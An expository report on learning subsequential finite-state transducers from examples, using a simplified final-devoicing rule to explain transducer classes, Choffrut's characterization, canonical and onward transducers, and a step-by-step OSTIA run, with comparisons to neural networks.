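# Learning subsequential finite-state transducers from finite data, and what the guarantees say about neural networks

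## Background: machines that rewrite strings and the problem of learning them

A finite-state transducer is a machine that reads one string of symbols and writes another, using a fixed amount of memory. A subsequential transducer reads its input once, from left to right. Its current state and the next symbol determine each step, and it may add a final string to its output when the input ends. Grammatical inference, the study of learning formal grammars and machines from examples, has algorithms that provably recover such a transducer from a suitable finite sample of its behaviour. Neural networks learn many of the same functions in quite different ways, and it is much less clear what the theorems imply for them.

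Functions of this kind arise when one notation must be converted to another by rule. Ginn, Palmer and Hulden (2026), in *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers*, list spelling-to-sound conversion, transliteration between scripts, word inflection (the verb *run* plus tags for third person, singular and present gives *runs*) and the modernization of old spellings (*thaire* gives *their*). Linguists use transducers to describe sound rules. In the 1990s engineers also tried them on translation. Vilar, Castellanos and colleagues (1995) conceded that subsequential transducers may be too simple for whole natural languages but argued that they can suffice in a limited domain.

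Neural networks have since largely replaced transducers in research, but transducers remain attractive for phone keyboards and embedded systems because they are fast and need few resources. Writing them by hand is slow, which is why researchers are interested in learning them from examples. Ginn and colleagues cite an estimate of about forty hours of expert work for a single transducer that handles basic inflection.

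### Strings, automata and transducers

An alphabet is a finite set of symbols, and a string, or word, is a finite sequence of them. Over the alphabet d, n, t, the strings include d, nd, dntt and the empty string, which has no symbols. A prefix of a string is any part that starts at the beginning, so the prefixes of dnt are the empty string, d, dn and dnt. The longest common prefix of a set of strings is the longest string that they all begin with. It is dn for dnt and dnd, and the empty string for t and dn, since their first letters differ.

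A finite automaton has finitely many states, connected by arrows labeled with symbols. It begins in a fixed start state, follows the matching arrow for each symbol it reads, and accepts the string if it finishes in an accepting state. For example, an automaton with two states, "d last" and "no d last", can accept exactly the strings that do not end in d. It starts in "no d last", which is the only accepting state. On dnd it moves to "d last", back to "no d last", and to "d last" again, so it rejects the string. The current state is the automaton's only memory, so however long the string is, this one stores only whether the last letter it read was d.

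A transducer is a finite-state machine that also writes output. Each arrow carries an input symbol and a string to write, which may be empty. For example, a transducer with one state that writes t whenever it reads d, and copies n and t, turns dnd into tnt. Because it has only one state, it has no memory and must treat every d the same way.

### Why a d has to wait

In many languages, a d sounds different at the end of a word. German speakers pronounce *Bad* ("bath") with a t at the end, but its plural *Bäder* with a d in the middle. Linguists call this final devoicing, and Russian, Dutch and Polish have it too. This report uses a simplified version as its example throughout. The inputs are all strings over d, n and t. A d at the end of the word becomes t and every other letter stays the same, so d becomes t, dn stays dn, nd becomes nt and dd becomes dt.

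Suppose a machine working from left to right has just read a single d. If the word stops there, the correct output is t. If an n follows, the correct output is dn. Any letter the machine wrote now would be wrong in one of the two cases, and it cannot take a letter back, so it has to write nothing until it reads the next letter or reaches the end of the word. In general, after reading a prefix, a machine can safely have written no more than the longest common prefix of all the outputs that are still possible, which after d is the empty string.

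Two states are enough to do the waiting:

| State | Reads d | Reads n | Reads t | Word ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing waiting (start) | writes nothing, moves to "d waiting" | writes n, stays | writes t, stays | writes nothing |
| d waiting | writes d, stays | writes dn, moves to "nothing waiting" | writes dt, moves to "nothing waiting" | writes t |

On dd, the machine writes nothing for the first letter. The second d shows that the first was not final, so the machine writes d for the first and holds the second. When the word ends, it writes t, which makes the full output dt. Two states suffice for words of any length because the machine never holds more than one d. The last column of the table gives the final output, the string that a state appends when the input ends there. Without it, the machine would lose the held letter. Chandlee and Heinz (2018), in *Strict Locality and Phonological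 Maps*, trace a machine of the same kind on datad. It writes nothing, da, t, a and nothing for the five letters, then t at the end of the word, which gives datat.

The machine has to wait because it is never allowed a choice of arrows. Chandlee and Heinz also draw a transducer for final devoicing that does not wait. It has two arrows for d. One writes d and leads to a state where the word must continue, and the other writes t and leads to a state where the word must end. A path counts only if it reads the whole word and stops in an accepting state, and each word has exactly one such path. The function is therefore well defined, but running the machine requires following both paths or looking ahead.

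The same thing happens with words in place of letters. *Machine Translation using Neural Networks and Finite-State Models* (Castaño, Casacuberta and Vidal, 1997) gives a small subsequential transducer that translates *un triangulo* as "a triangle" and *un triangulo grande* as "a large triangle". The two translations share only the "a", so after reading *un triangulo* the machine can't output the noun until the input shows whether an adjective follows. Until then, its state has to record which noun it read, because the machine also translates phrases about squares.

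### From finitely many examples to infinitely many inputs

In the learning problem, the learner sees only a finite list of pairs, each an input with its correct output. From these it has to produce a machine that is right on every input, including the infinitely many that are not on the list. As Chandlee and Heinz point out, final devoicing applies to every possible word, not just the words a speaker knows. It applies even to ddd, which is probably not a word in any language.

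A machine with a branch for each example reproduces the list perfectly but, as Ginn and colleagues note, does not generalize at all. Learning is difficult because many other machines also fit the list. In the four pairs above, d gives t, dn gives dn, nd gives nt, and dd gives dt. The final-d rule fits these pairs, but so do two other rules. One also changes d to t before another t, which fits because no input in the sample contains dt. The other changes a final d only in words of one or two letters. The first differs from the final-d rule on dt and the second differs from it on dnd, but the sample includes neither input, so it gives no basis for choosing among the three rules.

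Counting the candidate functions in a small case shows that a cleverer learner would not help. Thirteen words of up to three letters end in d (one of one letter, three of two letters and nine of three). If we consider only these words, and the only open question about each is whether its last d changes, there are 2^13 = 8,192 candidate functions. The sample settles three of the words, d, nd and dd, which leaves 2^10 = 1,024 candidates. Of these, 512 change the d in td and 512 leave it alone. The candidates split just as evenly on each of the other nine unseen words. Even if the sample covered twelve of the thirteen words, two candidates would remain, and they would disagree about the last word.

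*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) illustrates the general case with a statistician who gives equal weight to all k^n functions from n inputs to k outputs. Each observation rules out some functions, but at every unseen input, all k outputs remain equally probable. Results of this type are called no-free-lunch theorems, and they trace back to Hume's problem of induction.

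It helps to favor some candidates over others. Suppose the learner can assume that the machine's response to whatever comes next depends only on the last letter it read. Sixteen output strings then specify the function, one for each combination of four situations (the last letter was d, n or t, or there has been no letter yet) and four continuations (d, n, t or the end of the word). The pair nd, nt then gives information about td and every other word with a final d, because all these words end from the same situation.

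The four sample pairs reach seven of the sixteen blanks, and adding the word tdtnntt and the empty word would reach the other nine. Reaching a blank is not enough to fill it, because the examples show whole outputs and not which letter produced which piece. The learner has to work that out by comparing examples. For instance, d gives t and dn gives dn. These outputs have no common beginning, so the machine must have written nothing on the first d. Settling every blank this way takes more than six examples, but only finitely many.

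The assumption rules out some functions. One example is the function that changes a final d to t only if the word contains an even number of n's. It leaves nd alone and turns nnd into nnt, although n and nn end in the same letter, so no way of filling in the sixteen blanks can express it. A learner confined to that form would get this function wrong however many examples it saw. The standard learner in this field, OSTIA (Onward Subsequential Transducer Inference Algorithm), assumes only that some subsequential transducer, with any finite number of states, computes the function. This much weaker assumption admits both the even-n function and the final-d rule, but the learner has to determine more from the examples.

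*Absolutely No Free Lunches!* (2020) similarly holds that no universal learning algorithm is possible, but that learning becomes possible under strong enough assumptions. It describes the goal as finding the boundary between problems where failure is typical and problems where success is possible. For several classes of string functions, grammatical inference can give exact answers, under formal criteria that specify what the learner sees and what counts as success.

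An assumption of this sort can exclude some candidates, or it can rank them while leaving all of them possible. According to *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, a Bayesian statistician states such a ranking at the outset, as a prior probability for each hypothesis, while a frequentist introduces it along the way by choosing which hypotheses to test and in what order. Neural networks are also biased toward some hypotheses, though nobody explicitly chose that bias.

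### Neural networks as learners of string functions

A neural sequence-to-sequence model is a large formula with adjustable numbers, called weights, that takes an input string and the output so far and gives a probability for each possible next output symbol. Training usually starts from random weights and uses gradient descent, which repeatedly shifts them a little in the direction that makes the correct outputs in the sample more probable. A recurrent network reads one symbol at a time and updates a list of numbers after each. This list serves as a state, but its values vary continuously rather than coming from a finite set. A transformer, the architecture behind today's large language models, has no such running state and computes each new symbol from all the earlier positions. Neither has a table of states like the one above, and nobody writes down the set of candidate functions.

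Networks must still be restricted in some way, or they would do no better on unseen words than a coin toss. *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century* (2023) makes a similar argument against the view of deep networks as blank slates. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) offers a partial account of the restriction. It reports that modern networks, including GPT models with their random initial weights, are biased toward solutions of low Kolmogorov complexity, which are those a short computer program can produce. Real-world data also tend to be compressible, so this bias often suits them. It would favor the final-d rule, which fits on one line, over a typical member of the 8,192 counted above, which needs a list of thirteen separate verdicts. It would help much less against the two rival rules, which also fit on one line.

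In practice the unwritten preference can beat a written one when examples are few. Castaño and colleagues trained recurrent networks and OSTIA on the same pairs of Spanish and English sentences, all of them descriptions of simple arrangements of shapes with a vocabulary of about thirty words, and tested both on 6,000 new sentences. These are the shares of test sentences that each method translated from Spanish into English without a mistake:

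| Training pairs | OSTIA | OSTIA with limits on word order | Recurrent network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.6% | 18.8% | 86.7% |
| 1,500 | 25.2% | 58.6% | 97.9% |

Simple statistical models of the two languages set the limits on word order, which kept the transducer from accepting or producing implausible sequences. The comparison is somewhat uneven because each network also saw a window of words on both sides of the current one, so it had less need to delay its output. The networks also took days or weeks to train, while OSTIA took minutes. Still, the networks did far better at 500 pairs, even though only OSTIA has a learning guarantee. That guarantee applies to samples that contain the right examples, and OSTIA can do very poorly on samples that lack them.

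Theorems about OSTIA and its relatives apply to neural networks in one respect, since no learner can distinguish two functions from a sample alone if they agree on every example in it. The positive theorems are harder to apply to networks. Each establishes that a particular algorithm returns the right machine once the sample contains certain examples, and the proof follows the steps of that algorithm, none of which gradient descent takes. A sample that is sufficient for OSTIA contains the information that singles out the target among subsequential functions, but whether a network uses that information has to be tested by experiment. In *Benchmarking Compositionality with Formal Languages*, Valvoda, Saphra and colleagues (2022) chose finite-state transductions as test functions for neural models partly because this class has provable learning guarantees, so a network's failure cannot be explained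 by the task being unlearnable.

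## Subsequential functions among the rational relations

OSTIA assumes that some subsequential transducer computes the function behind the examples. We can see how much this assumption excludes by starting with everything a one-way finite-state machine can compute and adding restrictions one at a time.

### Relations and functions

A nondeterministic finite-state transducer may have several arrows leaving the same state for the same letter, each with its own output. It may also have arrows that read nothing. A path is successful if it begins in the start state, reads the whole input and stops in an accepting state. The machine pairs each input with the output of every successful path for that input, and the set of these pairs is a rational relation. The name comes from algebra, where "rational" describes sets built from finitely many elements by union, concatenation and repetition.

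One rational relation pairs each word with all its subwords, meaning whatever remains after deleting any number of its letters. A machine with a single state can compute it using two arrows for every letter, one that copies the letter and one that writes nothing. On dnt it has eight successful paths, which write dnt, dn, dt, nt, d, n, t and the empty string. The relation is not a function because it gives this one input several outputs.

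A rational function is a rational relation with at most one output for each input. Its machine may still have a choice of arrows, as long as all successful paths on the same input write the same string. *The many facets of string transducers* (Muscholl and Puppis, 2019) describes an algorithm that decides whether a given machine meets this condition by searching for an input with two successful paths that write different strings. The algorithm needs only one counter, which tracks how far one output has run ahead of the other.

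### When the delay has no limit

Some rational functions can be computed only by machines that have a choice of arrows. One example is the function that turns a^n b into b^n and a^n c into c^n, where a^n means n copies of a, so aaab becomes bbb and aaac becomes ccc. It is a partial function because it has no output for any other input. (The final-d rule is total, because it has an output for every input.) A nondeterministic machine computes the partial function with two branches. One writes b for every a and can finish only if the word ends in b, and the other does the same with c.

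No subsequential transducer computes this function. After reading n copies of a, the machine can't have written anything, because the output may still consist of b's or of c's. If the next letter is b and the word then ends, the machine has to write all n b's with one arrow and one final output. It has finitely many arrows and states, so the length of what it can write in those two steps is bounded, and it gives the wrong answer for any n above that bound. The final-d rule also forces a machine to wait, but for at most one letter, which a state can record.

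Whether a function is subsequential can also depend on the direction of reading. Moving the first letter of a word to the end (dnt becomes ntd) is subsequential because the machine can store the first letter in its state, copy the rest, and write the stored letter as its final output. Moving the last letter to the front (dnt becomes tdn) is rational but not subsequential, because a machine reading from left to right would have to read the whole word before writing anything. A machine reading from right to left could do it.

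Two deterministic passes in opposite directions are enough to compute every rational function. Elgot and Mezei proved this in 1965, and Mohri illustrates it in *Finite-State Transducers in Language and Speech Processing* with a function that replaces every x in a string of x's by a if the string's length is even, and by b if it is odd. The first pass goes from left to right and marks the letters alternately as x1 and x2. The second pass goes from right to left. The first mark it reads shows whether the length is odd or even, so it can write the correct letter at every position. A single pass from the left fails only because it lacks this information about the rest of the string.

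Removing the final output as well leaves the sequential functions. A sequential machine can only add to what it has already written, so if one input is a prefix of another, its output must be a prefix of the other's output. The final-d rule is subsequential but not sequential, because it turns d into t and dn into dn, and t is not a prefix of dn. Mohri also gives an exact criterion due to Ginsburg and Rose. A total rational function that maps the empty string to itself is sequential if and only if adding a letter to the end of any input only appends a string to the output, with one fixed limit on the length of that string for all inputs.

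| Class | What its machines may do | Example that belongs to no narrower class |
|---|---|---|
| Rational relations | Choose among arrows and give several outputs for one input | Pairing a word with all its subwords |
| Rational functions | Choose among arrows, with at most one output for each input | a^n b to b^n and a^n c to c^n |
| Subsequential functions | Follow the only matching arrow and add a final output | The final-d rule |
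| Sequential functions | Follow the only matching arrow, with no final output | Doubling every letter |

### Copying and reversal

Writing a word twice (dn becomes dndn) and reversing it (dnt becomes tnd) lie outside all four classes. Filiot, in *Logic-Automata Connections for Transformations*, notes that even a nondeterministic one-way machine can't compute them. To reverse a long word, such a machine has to read the first half before the second but write them in the opposite order. A path could store the first half until it has written the second, or write a possible second half in advance and then check that the word ends that way. Either way, the machine has to remember a string about half as long as the word, and finitely many states can't do that for words of every length. Copying fails for the same reason.

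A two-way machine, which can move back and forth over its input, can compute both functions. To copy a word, it writes each letter as it reads from left to right, returns to the left end without writing, and then reads and writes the word again. To reverse a word, it moves to the right end without writing and writes the letters on the way back. Muscholl and Puppis point out that choice allows one-way machines to compute more functions but does not do so for two-way machines.

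Whether a one-way machine can compute a function can also depend on which inputs the function has to handle. Muscholl and Puppis give the example of writing the input twice when the only inputs are ab, abab, ababab and so on. A one-way machine can do this by writing ab for each letter it reads, because the output is so repetitive that the order in which the machine produces its parts does not matter.

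### Different names for the same classes

Authors name these classes differently. Muscholl and Puppis use "sequential" for functions whose machines have final outputs, noting in a footnote that the classical term is "subsequential". Jecker and Filiot (2015), in *Multi-Sequential Word Relations*, also use "sequential" for any function that an input-deterministic transducer computes. Mohri distinguishes the two terms. A reader who finds a theorem about sequential functions therefore has to check whether the machines in it have final outputs, because the final-d rule belongs to the class only if they do.

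Several authors have also widened the class. Mohri's p-subsequential transducers allow up to p final outputs in each state, to cover ambiguities such as words with two pronunciations. If speakers sometimes left a final d unchanged, for example, a machine could list both t and d as final outputs. Beros and de la Higuera (2014), in *A Canonical Semi-Deterministic Transducer*, instead let each arrow carry a finite set of strings, none of them a prefix of another. In both extensions an input can have several outputs, so the relation need not be a function. Colcombet, Petrişan and Stabile (2020), in *Learning automata and transducers*, follow Choffrut's definition, which adds an initial output, written before the machine reads anything. This adds no new functions, but it can reduce the number of states by one.

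### Testing whether a function is subsequential

Choffrut found a way to describe subsequential functions that does not mention machines at all. It uses a distance between strings:

D(u, v) = |u| + |v| − 2|u ∧ v|

Here |u| is the length of u, and u ∧ v is the longest common prefix of u and v. The distance is the total number of letters one has to delete from the end of u and then add to turn it into v. For example, dnt and dnd are at distance 2, because they share dn and each has one letter left over.

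A function has bounded variation if inputs that are close in this sense always have outputs that are close. More exactly, for every k there must be a K such that inputs at distance k or less have outputs at distance K or less. Choffrut's theorem is that a function is subsequential exactly when it meets two conditions:

1. It has bounded variation.
2. For every regular set of outputs (one that a finite automaton can recognize), the inputs that lead to those outputs also form a regular set.

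The second condition excludes functions like the one that outputs t for words of prime length and n for all others. Its outputs are never more than 2 apart, but no finite automaton can recognize prime lengths. Rational functions always meet the second condition, so only the condition on distances determines whether they are subsequential.

The final-d rule has bounded variation. Two different inputs with a common prefix x have outputs that share at least all of x except its last letter, so the outputs are at most 2 farther apart than the inputs. The worst case is d and dn, which are at distance 1 while their outputs, t and dn, are at distance 3. The function that maps a^n b to b^n and a^n c to c^n does not have bounded variation, because the two inputs are always at distance 2 but their outputs are at distance 2n, which grows without bound.

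Every subsequential function has bounded variation. A deterministic machine behaves identically on two inputs u and v until they diverge. After that, each remaining letter adds at most M letters of output, where M is the length of the longest output string on any arrow, and each final output adds at most N. The outputs are therefore at most M·D(u, v) + 2N apart, a bound from Mohri's proof.

Checking distances one pair at a time would never end, because there are infinitely many pairs of inputs. The twinning property turns the question into one about the diagram of a nondeterministic machine that computes the function. First remove any state that does not lie on a successful path. Then take two states that the machine can reach by reading the same string u, and suppose that another string v leads from each of them back to itself. Let p1 and p2 be the outputs on the way to the two states, and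 r1 and r2 the outputs around the two loops. The machine has the twinning property if, in every such case, one of these holds:

- Both loops write nothing.
- The loops write equally long strings, and the infinite strings p1 r1 r1 r1… and p2 r2 r2 r2… are identical.

The second option lets one path's output stay ahead of the other's by a fixed amount. For example, one path may have no output before the loop and add ab on each turn, while the other starts with a and adds ba. Both outputs follow the pattern ababab…, and the second is always one letter longer. The property rules out differences between the outputs that grow with every turn of the loop.

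The machine for a^n b and a^n c fails this test. The first a can lead to either branch, with output b on one and c on the other. Another a leads from each branch back to itself with the same output as before. The two loops write strings of equal length, but repeating them gives bbb… on one branch and ccc… on the other, which are different.

The nondeterministic machine for final devoicing described earlier satisfies the condition. It has an ordinary state, a state where the word must continue and a state where the word must end. The last two are the only pair of different states that the machine can reach by reading the same string. No arrow leaves the state where the word must end, so that state has no loop and the pair can't violate the condition. Two paths that read the same string and lead to the same state write the same output, because each word has only one successful path.

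Choffrut proved in 1978 that an algorithm can decide whether a given transducer computes a subsequential function. According to Jecker and Filiot, the twinning property allows a polynomial-time test. When a deterministic machine exists, Mohri's algorithm builds it directly by following all paths at once and keeping, for each state reached, the part of its output that is not yet common to all of them.

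In the machine for final devoicing, this list contains two states after a d: one where the word must continue, with d still to write, and one where the word must end, with t still to write. The two strings have no common beginning, so the new machine writes nothing yet. If an n follows, only the first path remains possible, and the machine writes dn. If another d follows, the pending outputs are dd and dt, so the machine writes the common d and is left with the same list. Only two lists occur, and they become the two states of the deterministic machine in the earlier table. In the machine for a^n b and a^n c, the pending strings are b and c after one a, bb and cc after two, and so on. Every a creates a new list, so the construction never stops.

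These tests all take a machine as input, but a learner has only examples. It can never tell from a finite sample that a function is not subsequential, because a deterministic machine with a branch for each example reproduces any finite list of inputs and outputs. The assumption that the target is subsequential therefore has to come from outside the data.

### Deciding whether two machines agree

Two machines are equivalent if they define the same relation. No algorithm can decide equivalence for rational relations in general. Muscholl and Puppis give a proof by Ibarra that starts from Post's correspondence problem, which is known to be undecidable. In this problem, we are given finitely many kinds of tile, each with one string on top and one below. We must decide whether some row of tiles, with repeats allowed, spells the same word along the top as along the bottom.

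For any such set of tiles, one can build a nondeterministic transducer that accepts every pair of strings except those that encode a solution. In a pair that encodes a solution, the input lists the tiles and then the word they spell, and the output has one mark for each letter of that word. Any other pair contains an error, and the transducer has paths that detect each kind of error. It uses the marks in the output to track its position in the word, because its states can't count that far. The transducer accepts every pair exactly when the puzzle has no solution. An algorithm that could test whether it is equivalent to a simple transducer that accepts every pair could therefore decide whether any such puzzle has a solution, which no algorithm can do.

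Equivalence becomes decidable when the transducers compute functions. Two such transducers are equivalent if they accept the same inputs and their union still gives at most one output for each input. Algorithms can check both conditions. For subsequential transducers this takes polynomial time. For nondeterministic transducers that compute functions, Muscholl and Puppis classify the problem as PSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. A researcher who has both the target transducer and a learned one can therefore check whether they agree on every input, without relying on test words.

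Culik and Karhumäki showed that for any number of states n, there is a length m such that two functional transducers with at most n states agree on every input if they agree on all inputs of up to m letters. A finite list of examples is therefore enough to determine the function if the number of states has a known limit. The list is impractical, though, because the number of inputs grows exponentially with m.

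### Tails

OSTIA needs no such limit in advance, but it does need a way to tell from a function's behavior how many states its machine requires. A state has to record whatever the input so far implies about the rest of the output. Let P(x) be the longest common prefix of all outputs f(xy), where y is any continuation for which f has an output. P(x) is the output already determined once the machine has read x. The tails of x are the pairs

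tails(x) = { (y, v) : f(xy) = P(x)v }

Each pair matches a continuation y with the output v that is still missing when the input turns out to be xy. For the final-d rule, the tails of four prefixes begin like this:

| Prefix x | P(x) | Missing if the word ends | Missing if d follows | Missing if n follows | Missing if t follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| empty | empty | empty | t | n | t |
| n | n | empty | t | n | t |
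| d | empty | t | dt | dn | dt |
| nd | n | t | dt | dn | dt |

Each of the last three columns assumes that the word ends after the next letter. The first two prefixes agree on every possible continuation, not just these three, and so do the last two. The final-d rule has only two sets of tails, one for words that end in d and one for all other words, including the empty one.

Oncina and García proved in 1991 that a function is subsequential exactly when it has finitely many distinct sets of tails. Chandlee, Eyraud and Heinz compare this result to the Myhill–Nerode theorem in *Learning Strictly Local Subsequential Functions*. By that theorem, a language is regular, meaning that a finite automaton recognizes it, exactly when it has finitely many distinct sets of tails. The tails of a string x are here the strings y for which xy belongs to the language. For example, the language of words that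 do not end in d has two sets of tails, one for each state of the automaton described earlier.

The version for functions has to subtract P(x) from the output first. Otherwise, even the function that copies its input would seem to need infinitely many states, because its full output after n always begins with n, its full output after nn always begins with nn, and so on. After subtraction, only a copy of the continuation remains, whatever came before, so one state is enough.

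One half of the theorem follows from how a machine works. If two prefixes lead to the same state, the machine writes the same output for any given continuation. The prefix may already determine part of that output, but it is the same part in both cases, so the two prefixes have the same tails. A function therefore cannot have more sets of tails than its machine has states. The function on a^n b and a^n c has infinitely many, because after a^n the output remaining for the continuation b is b^n, which differs for every n.

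### Building the canonical transducer

The other half of the theorem is a construction. It makes one state for each set of tails, and the result is the canonical transducer. Hao and Bowers (2019), in *Action-Sensitive Phonological Dependencies*, trace the idea of identifying states with tails back to Raney in 1958. The construction has three rules:

1. The start state is the set of tails of the empty string.
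2. From the state for x, the arrow for a letter a leads to the state for xa. It writes what is left of P(xa) after removing P(x).
3. The final output of the state for x is what is left of f(x) after removing P(x).

For the final-d rule, this gives the states "nothing held" and "d held", which the earlier table listed as "nothing waiting" and "d waiting". We can use the empty string as the example prefix for the first state and d for the second. In both cases P(x) is empty, so each arrow writes the whole of P(xa):

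| From | Reads | P(xa) | Writes | Moves to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing held | d | empty | nothing | d held |
| Nothing held | n | n | n | nothing held |
| Nothing held | t | t | t | nothing held |
| d held | d | d | d | d held |
| d held | n | dn | dn | nothing held |
| d held | t | dt | dt | nothing held |

In the fourth row, the input so far is dd, and the output could be dt, ddn or ddt, among others. The longest prefix they all share is d, so P(dd) is d. For the final outputs, "nothing held" adds nothing because the empty input has an empty output. The input d has the output t, and none of that was determined before the input ended, so "d held" adds t.

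The choice of example prefix makes no difference. If we use nd for "d held", P(nd) is n and P(ndn) is ndn. Removing n from the front of ndn leaves dn, as in the table. The canonical transducer is unique apart from the names of its states, and Muscholl and Puppis note that a polynomial-time algorithm can build it from any subsequential transducer for the function.

### Writing output as early as possible

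The canonical transducer is onward, meaning that it never delays output that is already determined. To check this property, Hao and Bowers collect the output strings on all the arrows leaving each state except the start state, together with that state's final output. The machine is onward if, at every such state, these strings do not all begin with the same symbol. If they did, the machine would be certain to write that symbol next and could have written it earlier. Equivalently, whenever an onward machine has read x and is not in its start state, it has written exactly P(x).

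The check for onwardness must include the final output. The arrows leaving "d held" write d, dn and dt, which all begin with d, so the d is uncertain only because the final output is t. The formal definition in Chandlee and colleagues mentions only the arrows, so read literally it would count this machine as not onward. Treating the end of the word as a letter with its own arrow, as their diagrams do, fixes the problem.

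The start state is an exception because its output has no earlier step to move to. One example is the function that puts an n in front of every word. All prefixes have the same tails, so one state should be enough, but a one-state machine cannot write the n only once. The machine needs either an initial output or a separate start state, whose arrows write nd, nn and nt and whose final output is n. Eyraud (2019), in *Grammatical Inference*, places a marker at the beginning of every input, so that the machine can write the initial output when it reads the marker.

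Moving output backward can make any subsequential transducer onward. Eyraud's procedure finds the longest common prefix of everything the machine can write as it leaves a state, removes that prefix from the outputs leaving the state, and appends it to the output of every transition entering the state. The machine then writes the same letters one step sooner, so it still computes the same function. Repeating this for all states makes the machine onward after finitely many steps, without adding or removing states or transitions.

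For example, here is a machine for the final-d rule that delays every letter, not just d. It always holds the last letter it read and writes it at the next step:

| State | Reads d | Reads n | Reads t | Word ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | nothing | nothing | nothing | nothing |
| n held | n | n | n | n |
| t held | t | t | t | t |
| d held | d | d | d | t |

The entries show what the machine writes. Reading d always leads to "d held", reading n to "n held" and reading t to "t held".

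Everything that leaves "n held" begins with n, so we remove that n from the whole row and append it to the four arrows that enter the state, which are the ones in the "Reads n" column. The arrow from "n held" to itself loses an n at the front and gains one at the end, so it still writes n. The same step for "t held" moves its t into the "Reads t" column. The row for "d held" contains both d and t, so nothing there can move. The result is onward:

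| State | Reads d | Reads n | Reads t | Word ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | nothing | n | t | nothing |
| n held | nothing | n | t | nothing |
| t held | nothing | n | t | nothing |
| d held | d | dn | dt | t |

Chandlee and colleagues draw this four-state machine for final devoicing, whose states record the last letter read. The first three rows are now identical, and their arrows lead to the same states, so we can merge these three states into one. This leaves the canonical two-state transducer. Before we moved any output, no two rows matched, even though the same three states already had the same tails.

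## How OSTIA builds a transducer from examples

We had a complete machine when we reduced four states to two, but a learner has only a list of pairs. OSTIA comes from Oncina's 1991 doctoral thesis, and Oncina, García and Vidal (1993) presented it in the journal article *Learning Subsequential Transducers for Pattern Recognition Interpretation Tasks*. The algorithm builds a machine with a branch for each example, then moves output toward the start and merges states, as we did by hand. The table of states now has gaps, because a sample does not show what happens after every prefix. OSTIA therefore merges two states whenever nothing in the sample shows that they differ, even if the sample contains very little about one of them.

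### A tree of the examples

We can follow the algorithm on eight pairs from the final-d rule. The rule changes d to t and dd to dt, and it leaves the empty word, n, t, dn, dt and ddn unchanged.

OSTIA first builds a prefix tree, which has one state for every prefix of an input in the sample. We'll name each state after its prefix, in capitals, so DD is the state after dd, and START is the state before any letter. At first the arrows write nothing, and each state's final output is the whole output for its word. This tree reproduces the eight pairs and has no output for any other word.

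The algorithm then makes the tree onward, working from the tips of the branches back to START. The only output at DDN is its final output ddn, so the algorithm moves that whole string to the arrow from DD to DDN. DD now has two outputs, its final output dt and the ddn on the arrow to DDN. Both begin with d, so the algorithm moves one d up to the arrow into DD, which leaves t as the final output and dn on the arrow to DDN. The process stops at D because D's final output t and the d on the arrow to DD have no common beginning.

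| State | Output stored at first | Arrow into the state now writes | Final output now |
|---|---|---|---|
| START | empty | (no arrow) | empty |
| D | t | nothing | t |
| N | n | n | empty |
| T | t | t | empty |
| DD | dt | d | t |
| DN | dn | dn | empty |
| DT | dt | dt | empty |
| DDN | ddn | dn | empty |

### Merging states

OSTIA takes the states in the order of the table, shortest first and alphabetically within each length. It tries to merge each state with the earlier states that remain, beginning with START, and keeps the first merge that works.

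To merge DD into D, for example, OSTIA redirects the arrow that enters DD so that it enters D, and gives D all of DD's arrows and its final output. If the two states have different final outputs, the merge fails and OSTIA undoes it. If both states have an arrow for the same letter, the machine is no longer deterministic, so OSTIA combines the two arrows and merges the states they lead to. One merge can therefore set off a chain of others, and if any of them fails, OSTIA undoes them all.

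These are all the merges that it tries on the eight pairs:

| Merge | What OSTIA finds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| D into START | Final outputs t and empty | Fails |
| N into START | Both final outputs empty, no arrows leave N | Succeeds |
| T into START | Both final outputs empty, no arrows leave T | Succeeds |
| DD into START | Final outputs t and empty | Fails |
| DD into D | Both final outputs t, and both arrows for n write dn, so DDN joins DN | Succeeds |
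| DN into START | Both final outputs empty, no arrows leave DN | Succeeds |
| DT into START | Both final outputs empty, no arrows leave DT | Succeeds |

Only START and D remain. They match the canonical transducer's states "nothing held" and "d held", so the machine is correct for words of every length, even though the longest example had three letters.

### Pushing output back

None of these merges had to combine arrows with different outputs, but adding a ninth pair, in which nd gives nt, leads to one that does. In the tree, nd is the only example that continues after n, so the arrow from N to ND writes t at once. That is too early, since the correct output for ndn is ndn.

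The problem appears when OSTIA merges N into START. START then has two arrows for d, one that writes nothing and leads to D, and one that writes t and leads to ND. OSTIA keeps what the two outputs have in common, which here is nothing, and pushes the rest past the next state, so t becomes the final output of ND. ND and D now both have the final output t, so they merge, and the machine again waits after every d.

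OSTIA cannot always push output back. Suppose that we remove the pair d, t from the original eight. The remaining words that begin with d all have outputs that begin with d, so the tree writes d as soon as it reads the first d. If OSTIA merges D into START, START has one arrow for d that writes d and returns to START, and another that writes nothing and leads to DD. To combine them, OSTIA would have to push the d written by the first arrow past START. But every word passes through START, so even the output for n would then begin with d, and OSTIA rejects the merge.

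In general, a state that comes earlier in the order than the one under consideration may have several arrows entering it, so OSTIA never pushes output past it. In outline, the whole algorithm is:

```
build the prefix tree of the sample and make it onward
for each state q after START, in order, if it still exists:
    for each remaining state p before q, in order:
        save the machine
        merge q into p
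        while some state has two arrows for the same letter:
            let one write v and lead to s, and the other
                write w and lead to t, with s before t
            if s is before q and v is not a prefix of w: fail
            u = longest common prefix of v and w
            push the rest of v back past s
            push the rest of w back past t
            merge t into s
        if some state has two different final outputs: fail
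        after a failure, restore the machine and try the next p
        after a success, go on to the next q
```

### The same run without ddn

If we remove ddn from the eight pairs and start again, DD is the tip of a branch, so its whole output moves up. The arrow into DD then writes dt, and DD's final output is empty.

| Merge | What OSTIA finds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| D into START | Final outputs t and empty | Fails |
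| N into START | Both final outputs empty, no arrows leave N | Succeeds |
| T into START | Both final outputs empty, no arrows leave T | Succeeds |
| DD into START | Both final outputs empty, no arrows leave DD | Succeeds |
| DN into START | Both final outputs empty, no arrows leave DN | Succeeds |
| DT into START | Both final outputs empty, no arrows leave DT | Succeeds |

The new machine differs from the correct one in a single arrow. After a second d, it writes dt and returns to START, when it should write d and stay in D. It turns ddn into dtn, and ddd into dtt where the rule gives ddt. It still fits all seven pairs and has two states, like the correct machine, so we can't detect the mistake from its fit or its size.

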